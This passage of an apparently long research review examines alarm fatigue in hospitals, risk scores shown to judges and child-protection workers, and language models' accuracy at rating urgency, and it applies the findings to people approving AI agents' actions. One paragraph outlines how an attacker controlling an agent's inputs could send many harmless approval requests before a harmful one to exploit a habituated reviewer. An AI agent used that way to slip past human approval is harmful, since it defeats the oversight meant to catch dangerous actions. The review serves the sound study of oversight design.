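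The results fitted the overload explanation better. Each additional reminder per visit lowered the acceptance rate by 30%, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders lowered it by 10%. About a quarter of reminders were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received them for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw did not affect acceptance.

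A fixed amount of time per visit could explain nearly all of the 30% drop in acceptance, even if clinicians read every reminder carefully. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. A clinician with time to act on only one reminder would accept one-third of them if there were three and one-quarter if there were four, a fall of 25%. Going from two reminders to three would produce a fall of 33%.

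Repeated alerts can also be uninformative. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time overrode 87.9% of its repeats, while those who had accepted it overrode 51.9%. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. A doctor who has already decided that a drug combination is safe for a patient has little reason to reconsider it at every renewal. But with an override rate of 99.9%, a repeat is very unlikely to make the doctor reconsider if the patient's condition has changed.

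To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. They also cite a contrasting study, in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

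### Severity tiers

Grading alerts by severity should help if clinicians ignore them because the important ones look like all the others. Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions, only one of which graded its alerts. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at that hospital and 34% at the other, according to *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

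The graded system did not let doctors continue past the most severe alerts, so the 100% acceptance rate for those alerts does not show that the severity label persuaded anyone. The result for moderately severe alerts is more informative because doctors could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of these alerts at the hospital with the graded system and 10% at the other. However, the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and the comparison did not establish whether the extra acceptances were correct.

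Severity tiers also depend on accurate grading. The teaching hospital whose prescribers overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts had put a routine combination of blood thinners in its top category. Reviewers could likewise start to disregard a "Critical" label if it often appears on harmless approval requests.

### A block that delayed treatment

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a near-absolute block on prescriptions that combined warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen its effect. Their randomised trial included 1,981 clinicians in Philadelphia, and the comparison group received the hospitals' usual warnings. The researchers counted it as a success if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

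Clinicians responded as intended to 57.2% of 194 alerts with the block and 13.5% of 148 without it, a large improvement by the standard of the override studies. But the trial ended early because the block had delayed the antibiotic for two patients and warfarin for two others, all of whom needed treatment immediately.

The block reduced the number of risky prescriptions that went through, but it also caused wrongful rejections. These rejections did not show up in the success measure, which counted every abandoned order as a good outcome. An approval system that forbids a class of commands could look equally successful if its operators counted the commands it blocked but not the urgent repairs it prevented.

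### Alerts about kidney injury

A more accurate and noticeable alert may still fail to improve outcomes. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, to an alert group or a group with no alert. When a clinician opened the record of a patient in the alert group, a pop-up appeared with a set of suggested orders. Kidney injury often goes unrecognised, so clinicians could plausibly have learned something new from the alert.

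Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had a worsening injury, needed dialysis or died, a difference well within chance. At the two non-teaching hospitals, though, 15.6% of patients with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. These hospitals had only 765 of the patients, and the researchers could not identify a cause, so the excess deaths could be due to chance. They are still a reason to test even seemingly harmless alerts before deploying them widely.

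Fatigue alone cannot explain the overall result, because the alerts did increase some recommended practices. Those changes did not measurably help patients. A doctor who is correctly warned that a patient has kidney injury still has to work out which treatment will improve it, much as a reviewer who is correctly warned that an action is risky still has to work out what to do instead.

### Cutting the number of alarms

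Many hospitals have tried to reduce alarms by changing limits, adding short delays or training staff. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observed an Iranian intensive care unit for 100 hours before and 100 hours after its nurses attended workshops on alarms. False alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%.

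Nurses made fewer effective responses, 245 compared with 270 before, but these made up a larger share because the total number of alarms fell faster, from 694 to 522. True alarms rose from 142 to 267, perhaps because the patients were sicker or the alarm limits had changed. Staff left fewer alarms unanswered, but without a comparison unit we can't tell how much of that improvement was due to the training.

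Override rates can fall even if people respond to each alert as they did before. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant drug interaction alerts. Suppose the pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital retired 50 that they always overrode. They would then override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%, without treating any alert differently. To find out whether people have become more attentive, researchers have to compare responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

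It can also be hard to know which alarms are safe to remove. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* describes a unit in which 94% of blood oxygen alarms were low priority, and 67% of those ended without anyone silencing them. The monitor's log could not show whether an infant had recovered unaided or a nurse had adjusted the oxygen supply, so some of these alarms may have been needed. Similarly, an approval log may show that an action caused no damage but not whether someone had first corrected it.

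Removing useless alarms still has value because each one interrupts somebody. However, Klopfenstein and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody knew whether reducing non-actionable alarms, or making alarms more informative in general, would lessen fatigue and improve responses. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports that severity tiers and alert-suppressing software have proved feasible, but in single-site studies.

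### Fatigue or good judgement?

People might ignore alarms because exposure has dulled their attention, or because they have correctly learned that most alarms do not matter. Both explanations predict high override rates and slow average responses. But people with dulled attention should also miss some important alarms, while people who have learned that most alarms do not matter should respond quickly to important ones whenever something distinguishes them from the rest.

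It is unrealistic to expect nurses to answer every alarm. In the 2017 study by Bonafide's team, there were 235 alarms for every actionable one. If checking each took two minutes, a nurse would spend nearly eight hours to find one that needed action, and would neglect other patients.

How much nurses should discount alarms depends on how much worse it is to miss an actionable alarm than to make a wasted trip. If it were 100 times as bad, answering would be worthwhile when more than about 1% of alarms were actionable, as in the earlier approval example. Nurses should then answer alarms in intensive care, where 12.9% were actionable, while the ward's alarms, at 1.0%, would be borderline. Nurses did respond faster in intensive care, with a median of 3.3 minutes compared with 9.8 on the ward. But if missing an actionable alarm were 1,000 times as bad, they should answer the ward's alarms promptly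 too, and delays of an hour would be hard to defend.

The strongest evidence for good judgement is that the nurses responded selectively. They reached lethal rhythm alarms in 1.2 minutes despite thousands of useless alarms of other kinds, and recent exposure to alarms made no difference once the researchers adjusted for other factors. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* reports that nurses observed on a children's ward also used clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond.

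The effort of checking matters too. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (2018), McFarlane, Doig and colleagues had 16 nurses each care for five simulated patients in a simulated hospital unit. The median response time to important alarms fell from 8.12 to 3.27 minutes when the nurses wore a device that made information about existing alarms easier to reach. Pure desensitisation would not predict this, because the nurses evidently could still respond to alarms when checking was easy. The experiment was small, and its lead author worked for Philips, which makes patient monitors. But the result agrees with the laboratory finding by Manzey and colleagues that the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check an alarm.

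Other findings are hard to explain as good judgement. Ancker and colleagues cite a review of patient records in which experts identified inappropriate overrides of warfarin alerts. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. Clinicians who were only skipping useless alerts would have no reason to make more mistakes on the important ones. Ancker and colleagues also cite a simulation in which clinicians under time pressure mishandled some drug alerts because they responded without conscious attention.

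Surveys are less useful for separating the explanations. Ali and Alharbi (2024) surveyed 216 nurses in Saudi Arabia for *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*. Fatigue scores averaged 27.6 among nurses who estimated that less than 30% of alarms were non-actionable, and 35.4 among those who estimated more than 70%. But tired nurses may give higher estimates of how many alarms are non-actionable. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer.

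A fatigue questionnaire may also miss people who have stopped paying attention to alerts. Some clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported little fatigue from poor alerts because they no longer relied on them. A reviewer who approves every AI request without reading it might likewise report little fatigue.

Most unanswered alarms and overridden alerts probably occur because people sensibly discount them, and overload probably explains some of the mistakes on the few that matter. The evidence that people get used to an alert over time is weaker. These explanations can also combine, because someone with good reason to skip most alerts gets practice at skipping them, and may eventually skip one before reading far enough to notice that it is an exception.

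### From ignored alarms to reflexive approvals

People who ignore an alarm and people who approve a request reflexively are both choosing the response that takes the least effort, even though the first leads to inaction and the second to action.

| Signal | Easiest response | Immediate result | Harm if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside alarm | Carry on with other work | No one checks the patient | Help comes late |
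| Medication alert | Override it | The prescription goes ahead | The patient gets a dangerous combination |
| Near-absolute block | Abandon the order | The patient does not get the drug | Needed treatment comes late |
| Approval request | Click Allow | The agent acts | The harmful action takes place |

When an AI agent needs consent to act, ignoring its request stops the work. The reviewer usually wants the work done, so clicking Allow is the easiest way to continue. An agent that proceeds unless someone vetoes it is more like a bedside monitor, because doing nothing can lead to harm.

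Overriding a medication alert is the closest match to approving an AI agent's actions, but doctors wrote the prescription and often know why the warning does not apply. Someone who approves an agent's script did not write it and may know nothing about its contents. The high share of appropriate overrides in hospitals is therefore no reason to assume that quick approvals of an agent's actions are equally sound.

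Nurses can also learn from waiting. If an alarm stops after ten seconds, the problem has often passed, and if it continues, the nurse has more reason to respond. A script awaiting approval doesn't change while the reviewer waits, so the reviewer can learn about it only by reading it, asking someone or running a check.

It is reasonable to give less weight to warnings that are usually false, but doing so is riskier for approvals when an attacker is involved. A loose sensor sets off alarms whether or not a nurse is paying attention, while an attacker who controls what an agent reads might be able to arrange many harmless requests before a harmful one. A reviewer who has correctly learned that such requests are nearly always safe would then be easiest to deceive. Past accuracy is a good guide only if the next request comes from the same source as the earlier ones.

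The hospital studies also measured mostly speed and acceptance, not how often staff dealt correctly with the alarms that mattered. Even a large video study recorded only 50 actionable alarms among 11,745, too few to show much about that. The evidence supports the prediction that reviewers will give less attention to requests and warnings that have rarely mattered, particularly where checking takes a lot of work. It does not show how many harmful requests they would miss.

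## Risk scores shown to clinicians, judges and child-protection workers

Most hospital alarms react to something already under way, such as low blood oxygen. Risk scores often concern something that hasn't happened yet or that nobody has noticed, such as sepsis, a missed court date or the abuse of a child. In several studies, chance determined which cases came with a score, so these studies can show whether the scores changed decisions and whether anyone benefited.

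### From a probability to a coloured label

A score usually goes through several steps before it reaches the screen. A statistical model estimates a probability, which software may convert into points or a rank. A designer then chooses cut-offs that divide the scale into bands and gives each band a name and often a colour.

Suppose an approval screen shows a request in green if its estimated chance of harm is below 5%, in amber from 5% up to 20%, and in red from 20%. A request at 19.8% gets an amber "Medium risk" label and one at 20.1% gets a red "High risk" label, although the difference is probably smaller than the model's error. A request at 90% gets the same red label, although it is more than four times as likely to be harmful as the one at 20.1%. The cut-offs may also be unsuitable for the reviewer's decision. A reviewer who should refuse anything above about 1%, as in the earlier examples,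 would have to refuse some green requests.

From 2011 to 2013, Kentucky's bail courts sorted defendants into three risk levels. Court staff gave each defendant points, mostly for criminal history. A total of 0–5 was "low" risk, 6–13 "moderate" and 14–24 "high". As Albright (2025) explains in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, staff told judges the level over the phone but not the points. A defendant with 13 points therefore sounded as risky as one with 6, and less risky than one with 14.

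In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who made up 90% of cases. Judges had previously released defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. The recommendation applied up to a cut-off of 14 points on the risk score, but a cut-off of 4 would have matched existing practice. The choice of 14 reflected how lenient legislators wanted judges to be, and many other cut-offs could have been used with the same scores.

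Ranks can also mislead because they are not proportional to risk. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a Colorado child-protection tool that scored children from 1 to 20 by their estimated chance of entering foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The risk more than tripled between 15 and 20, although the score rose by only a third. The screen also showed the probability in a corner, but workers seem to have discussed only the score.

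### Sepsis scores in hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Many US hospitals use a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of medical record software. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that an independent test by Wong and colleagues in 2021 found that the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis, and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At those rates, in a hospital where 70 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, the model would flag about 190 patients, including 23 of the 70 with sepsis.

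The performance of sepsis models varies widely between hospitals. Researchers often measure it as the probability that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of Epic's first model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital stays for a second version, which hospitals train on their own data. That version still produced many alerts, only a small share of which were correct, as is common when a condition is rare.

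Even a correct score may add little to what the clinician already suspects. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that Epic's first model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The model's reported success rate fell from 87% to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. If a score rises because a doctor has ordered a test for infection, the doctor learns nothing new from it. Similarly, a risk score based only on an agent's description of its own action would add little for a reviewer who has read that description.

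At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, which may reflect alarm fatigue, heavy workloads or a sensible response to poor alerts. Clinicians engaged far more with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors. TREWS produced 31,591 alerts across 469,419 hospital visits, or about one for every 15. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, and for 73% within three hours, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

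Adams and colleagues (2022) found that death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians responded to a TREWS alert within three hours than among those whose clinicians did not. The two groups of patients may have differed from the start, so this comparison cannot show that the alert or the quick response saved lives.

For example, suppose responding quickly makes no difference to survival. Of 100 patients with obvious sepsis, 10 die, and clinicians respond promptly to 80. Of 100 patients with confusing symptoms and other serious illnesses, 20 die, and clinicians respond promptly to 40. The death rate would then be 13.3% with a prompt response and 17.5% without one, only because clinicians responded promptly to more of the patients who were already likelier to survive. Researchers can adjust for the differences that medical records capture, but not for everything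 a clinician notices at the bedside.

Random assignment avoids this problem. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes the SCREEN trial, which covered 45 wards in five hospitals. An electronic sepsis alert ran on every ward but was hidden from staff at first. Every two months, the alert became visible on five more wards, in random order. The researchers could therefore compare deaths within 90 days between similar patients whose clinicians could see the alert and those whose clinicians could not, whether or not anyone responded to it.

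A single-centre trial in Thailand also randomly assigned the alert to groups of patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. This shows that a risk alert can speed up the right treatment. But the measure counts only patients who had sepsis, so it would miss any increase in unnecessary antibiotics among patients without it.

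### Scores in bail hearings and sentencing

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment scores a defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge saw the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases.

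*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compared the judge's decisions in those cases with the recommendations. The table combines the two sets of results.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| **Decisions** | | |
| Signed promise only | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail, where the formula recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail, where the formula recommended a promise | 15% | 11% |
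| **Later outcomes** | | |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The score influenced who received cash bail, although the judge was lenient in 705 cases in the group with the score and 705 in the group without it. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 24.5% when the judge had. Later outcomes differed only slightly between the groups, and those differences could easily be due to chance.

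It is hard to tell whether the judge's decisions became more accurate, because nobody knows how a defendant who received cash bail would have behaved if released on a promise. But random assignment should give both groups the same share of people who would commit a crime if released this way, so better decisions would lead to fewer releases followed by a crime and more releases without one. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the error rate for new crimes was 1.7 percentage points lower with the score, a difference well within chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated outcome data, in which only 18% of defendants missed court, and also found no significant improvement.

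The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in about 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. These results are interim and cover only one judge, and other judges might use the score better or worse.

Risk scores also changed judges' decisions in felony sentencing. The 2019 version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* reports longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The published version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

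Judges departed from the scores in a consistent way, by being lenient to young defendants despite their high risk of reoffending. If the only goal is to prevent crime, this leniency made the scores less useful. But a judge may think young people are less to blame for what they do or have more to lose from prison, and a prediction of reoffending measures neither. Stevenson and Doleac interpret the leniency as a sign that judges had other goals.

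### Scores for reports of child maltreatment

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a score from 1 to 20 to the workers who decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. If a child scored 18 or more for the risk of entering foster care, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of facts about a family's past. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers had seen. The fault created something like seeded cases, although a correctly calculated score is still only an estimate.

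| Reports | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for the "mandatory" label, before the tool's launch | 58% |
| Correct score called for the label, after the launch | 71% |
| Workers saw the label | 66% |
| Workers saw the label by mistake | 57% |
| Workers saw a score of 11–15 that was too low | almost 60% |
| Workers saw any other score of 11–15 | about 30% |

The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, so again the tool mainly affected which reports workers chose. They investigated more of the highest-risk reports and fewer of the low-risk and moderate-risk ones. They followed the label less often when it was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken label, and we can't tell how many of those families they would have investigated anyway.

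Workers were much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the correct score called for the "mandatory" label, they were about equally likely to investigate regardless of the score they saw, even if it was more than 12 points too low. When a score was too high, they investigated about as often as they would have if it had been correct, except in the highest band. Believing a score that is too low can leave a child in danger, while believing one that is too high puts a family through an intrusive visit.

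The investigations suggest that the corrections were sound. Among investigated families with scores of 11–15, more than half of those whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. The share of all investigations that led to services or to a link with an open case rose from 37% before the launch to 44% afterwards, though other changes may have contributed.

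Grimon and Mills randomly assigned families in Colorado, so their experiment gives stronger evidence about outcomes. For 17 months, teams of about five workers could see the 1–20 scores for some families but not others. The trial included 4,681 children.

The overall share of reports that led to an investigation did not change, and teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. But children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07). An index of six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment also improved, and that result was just significant (p = 0.046).

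Grimon and Mills attribute the improvement to better choices about whom to investigate. Children the teams chose not to investigate came to less harm when the teams had seen scores, which suggests that the teams missed fewer children in danger. With the tool, investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Teams with scores wrote more often in their notes about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated reports, such as those with uncertainty in the notes.

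The score could improve decisions without workers following it, because it summarised family history they would otherwise have had to look up. Grimon and Mills suggest that this left workers more attention for the new allegation. They cannot rule out that seeing any number would have helped by reminding workers to consider the family's past.

Supervisors in another randomised trial followed high scores more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Reports of maltreatment fell afterwards. Part of that fall may have occurred because children in foster care had left the homes that earlier reports were about, so it does not prove that every extra placement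 was right.

### Learning from a score or avoiding blame

People may follow a high score because they learn something about the case from it, or because they fear blame if they ignore it and things go wrong. Learning from the score should help them distinguish high-risk cases from low-risk ones, while fear of blame would only change the level of risk at which they act.

Albright's model shows how blame can change a decision even when beliefs about risk stay the same. In it, a judge requires money bail when

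P(misconduct) × cost of blame > P(detention) × cost of detention

P(misconduct) is the chance that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or be rearrested, and P(detention) is the chance that a defendant who has to pay will stay in jail. Suppose P(misconduct) is 20% and the judge gives the blame for it a weight of 10, while P(detention) is 50% and has a weight of 3. Misconduct then scores 2.0 (20% × 10) and detention scores 1.5 (50% × 3), so the judge requires money bail. If an official recommendation to release lowers the weight of blame to 6, the misconduct score falls to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant without money bail, even though the defendant's risk has not changed.

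The Kentucky reform made it possible to test whether judges respond only to information about risk. Judges had already heard the risk level in about 80% of cases before the law added a recommendation, and staff calculated the level in the same way afterwards, so the recommendation gave judges little new information about risk. After allowing for the cases in which the level was new to them, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants just below the cut-off for "high" risk.

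The effect also appeared where judges could hardly have learned anything from the risk level. For people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to the legislature if a release went badly. The results also fit other explanations. Judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or may have accepted the recommendation because that took less effort than giving a reason to depart from it, although a reason could be as short as "flight risk".

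Judges' behavior around elections also suggests that fear of blame affects how they use risk scores. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and that their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. An approaching election makes a mistaken release more damaging for the judge without making the score more informative. Misconduct before trial barely changed, so following the score more closely did little to protect the public.

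Albright also describes a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after setting low bail for someone who later committed a lethal crime. Critics objected, among other things, that the bail did not match the risk assessment. Critics can therefore use a high score against an official who departed from it.

Fear of blame explains less of what workers did in child protection. Colorado workers faced no penalty for ignoring the tool, and they did not investigate more high-scoring children, although people worried about blame probably would have. In Allegheny County, a low score would have helped workers defend a decision not to investigate, but they often investigated when the score was lower than it should have been. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged some of them from overriding the "mandatory" label, though they overrode it in about a third of cases.

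Both motives could affect someone approving an agent's actions. A reviewer who refuses a request marked "Risk 82/100" is unlikely to face blame, while one who approves it leaves a record of having ignored a warning. If the score is often wrong, fear of blame will cause many wrongful rejections that few people notice. A low score gives the reviewer an excuse to approve without checking the request.

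### What people can add to a score

People tended to improve on a score when they had relevant information that the model lacked. The Colorado model did not use the current allegation, so a child with no history of contact with child protection would get a low score even if a caller clearly alleged sexual abuse, which state law requires workers to investigate. Similarly, a child with a long history would get a high score even if the new complaint did not amount to abuse or neglect. Workers knew what went into the score, so they knew what they had to judge for themselves.

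In Allegheny County, workers could hear what the caller said and look up the family's records themselves, which the fault in the scoring tool had not damaged. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who have always worked with a score would correct its errors as well as these workers did.

The Dane County judge had a police officer's account of the incident and sometimes heard about the defendant's job, family and time in the community. This extra information may help explain why the judge required less unnecessary cash bail than the formula would have. But also showing the judge the formula's recommendation did not make the decisions measurably better, so a person with two sources of information won't necessarily combine them well.

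Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if Colorado had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, children would probably have fared no better than they did with teams who could see the score and ignore it. Requiring workers to investigate the very highest scores might have helped teams without the tool, because later harm among children who scored 20 but whom those teams did not investigate was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. The requirement would have done little for teams with the tool, for whom the figure was only about 0.1.

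Seeing the score sometimes helped correct workers' decisions as well. Teams that didn't see it investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with similar scores, while teams that saw it investigated both groups at similar rates. The trial included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is uncertain.

The errors people correct may depend on the outcomes they most want to avoid. Child-protection workers mostly caught scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were mistakenly lenient for violent offences. A test that includes only one kind of wrong score could therefore make the same people look vigilant or careless, depending on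 which kind it includes.

Someone approving an agent's command might know that a colleague asked for the change, that the server holds live customer data or that no backup exists. If the risk score omits these facts, the reviewer can correct it up or down. A reviewer who knows only what is on the screen has much less to add. The Colorado teams also had time to use what they knew, and spent 15 minutes or more on about a quarter of the reports.

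## How accurately AI systems judge urgency

The risk scores in the bail and child-protection studies came from statistical models that each estimated a defined outcome. A general-purpose language model that labels a request "Critical" may have no defined outcome to estimate, and bases the label on whatever text it has processed. Researchers have tested language models' urgency ratings in medicine and software security, mostly by comparing them with those of human experts.

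### Emergency departments

*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. It compared the models' urgency ratings with those that 25 physicians had given when the patients arrived. Both used the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The models chose the same level as the physicians in 34% (Grok) to 59% (DeepSeek) of cases. On average, every model rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, by 0.15 to 0.74 of a level.

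These averages do not show serious errors in the other direction. GPT-5 in its Instant mode leaned least towards urgency, but it predicted admission for fewer than a quarter of the patients the physicians admitted. Qwen predicted about 79% of admissions but also predicted admission for about 43% of the patients the physicians did not admit.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) found that five models used level 1, the most urgent rating, too rarely. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate of them, gave that rating to 1.6% of patients, compared with 16.8% in the human ratings, and rated 78% of the true level 1 cases as level 2. A screen that showed only level 1 in red would fail to highlight most of those cases.

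Most of these tests supply all the facts at once. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead showed six models 475 conversations between nurses and patients, and asked them to rate urgency at five points along the way. The models picked out relevant facts from later turns, but the probability they gave to the correct level fell as the conversation went on. Their ratings clustered at the middle levels, and the models agreed with each other more than with the correct answers. Asking a second model to confirm an urgency label may therefore be a weak check.

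Published results vary widely. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* cites agreement with human raters from 0.125 to 0.899, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mix of cases also affects accuracy. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports that six models were right 89% of the time, but half of its 50 cases were emergencies, which the models recognised well. They more often confused cases that needed a routine appointment with those that needed only observation at home.

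### Health chatbots and patients' messages

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 invented cases, described in messages written as if by patients or their relatives. The researchers set the correct level of urgency for each case in advance.

| Correct advice | Chatbots were right | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
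|---|---|---|---|
| Routine care | 46.2% | 53.8% | – |
| Assessment within a week | 19.6% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Assessment within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | 47.6% | 0% |
| Immediate assessment | 94.5% | – | 5.5% |

In 763 of the 786 errors, the chatbot rated the case too urgent. The chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify the errors, because it was "high" in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 missed emergencies. Some disagreement was inevitable, since two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Newer models were not consistently better. Across four model families, the change in overall accuracy from the older model to the newer one ranged from a drop of 5 percentage points to a gain of 25.

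By a rough calculation from these figures, 62–66% of the "immediate" labels were right. A quarter of the test cases were emergencies. If only 2% had been emergencies, with the other urgency levels in the same proportions to each other, only about 10% of the "immediate" labels would have been right. A queue of mostly routine cases would produce fewer false emergencies, because most of the false emergencies in the test were cases that needed care within 24–48 hours.

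Ramaswamy and colleagues compared advice from ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, with the judgement of three physicians on 60 written cases. The advice was too urgent for 65% of non-urgent cases and not urgent enough for 52% of emergencies, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (epocrates, 2026) reports that the odds of less urgent advice were almost 12 times as high when a message played down the symptoms.

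The 52% figure is based on four of the cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, each presented in 16 versions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each case to six other models and varied how they asked the question.

| Message | Form of answer | Emergencies rated too low |
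|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four letters, with explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter only | 21% |

The free-text answers that counted as errors typically told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a test result was bad or symptoms returned. The scoring recorded this advice only as "within 24–48 hours". A one-word label on an approval screen could omit the same kind of condition. For example, "Restart the server now if orders are still failing" might become "Critical", which leaves out a condition the reviewer could check in seconds.

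*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review, reports smaller errors, with the tools rating between 2% and 17% of cases too low and between 8% and 29% too high. The studies defined errors differently, and the 2% figure may count only harmful under-rating.

### Severity ratings for software flaws

Security teams rate flaws from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and often use the score to decide what to fix first. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to score 240 reports from outside researchers, then compared the results with the scores that each researcher and the software's maker had agreed on. At best, a model gave the correct severity level for 49.6% of reports, while answering "Medium" every time would have been right for 39.2%.

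Feng and colleagues tried up to four kinds of prompt with each model. Depending on the model and prompt, the models scored 45% to 91% of reports too high and 7% to 48% too low. When the prompt included a worked example, no model recognised more than one of the 25 low-severity flaws.

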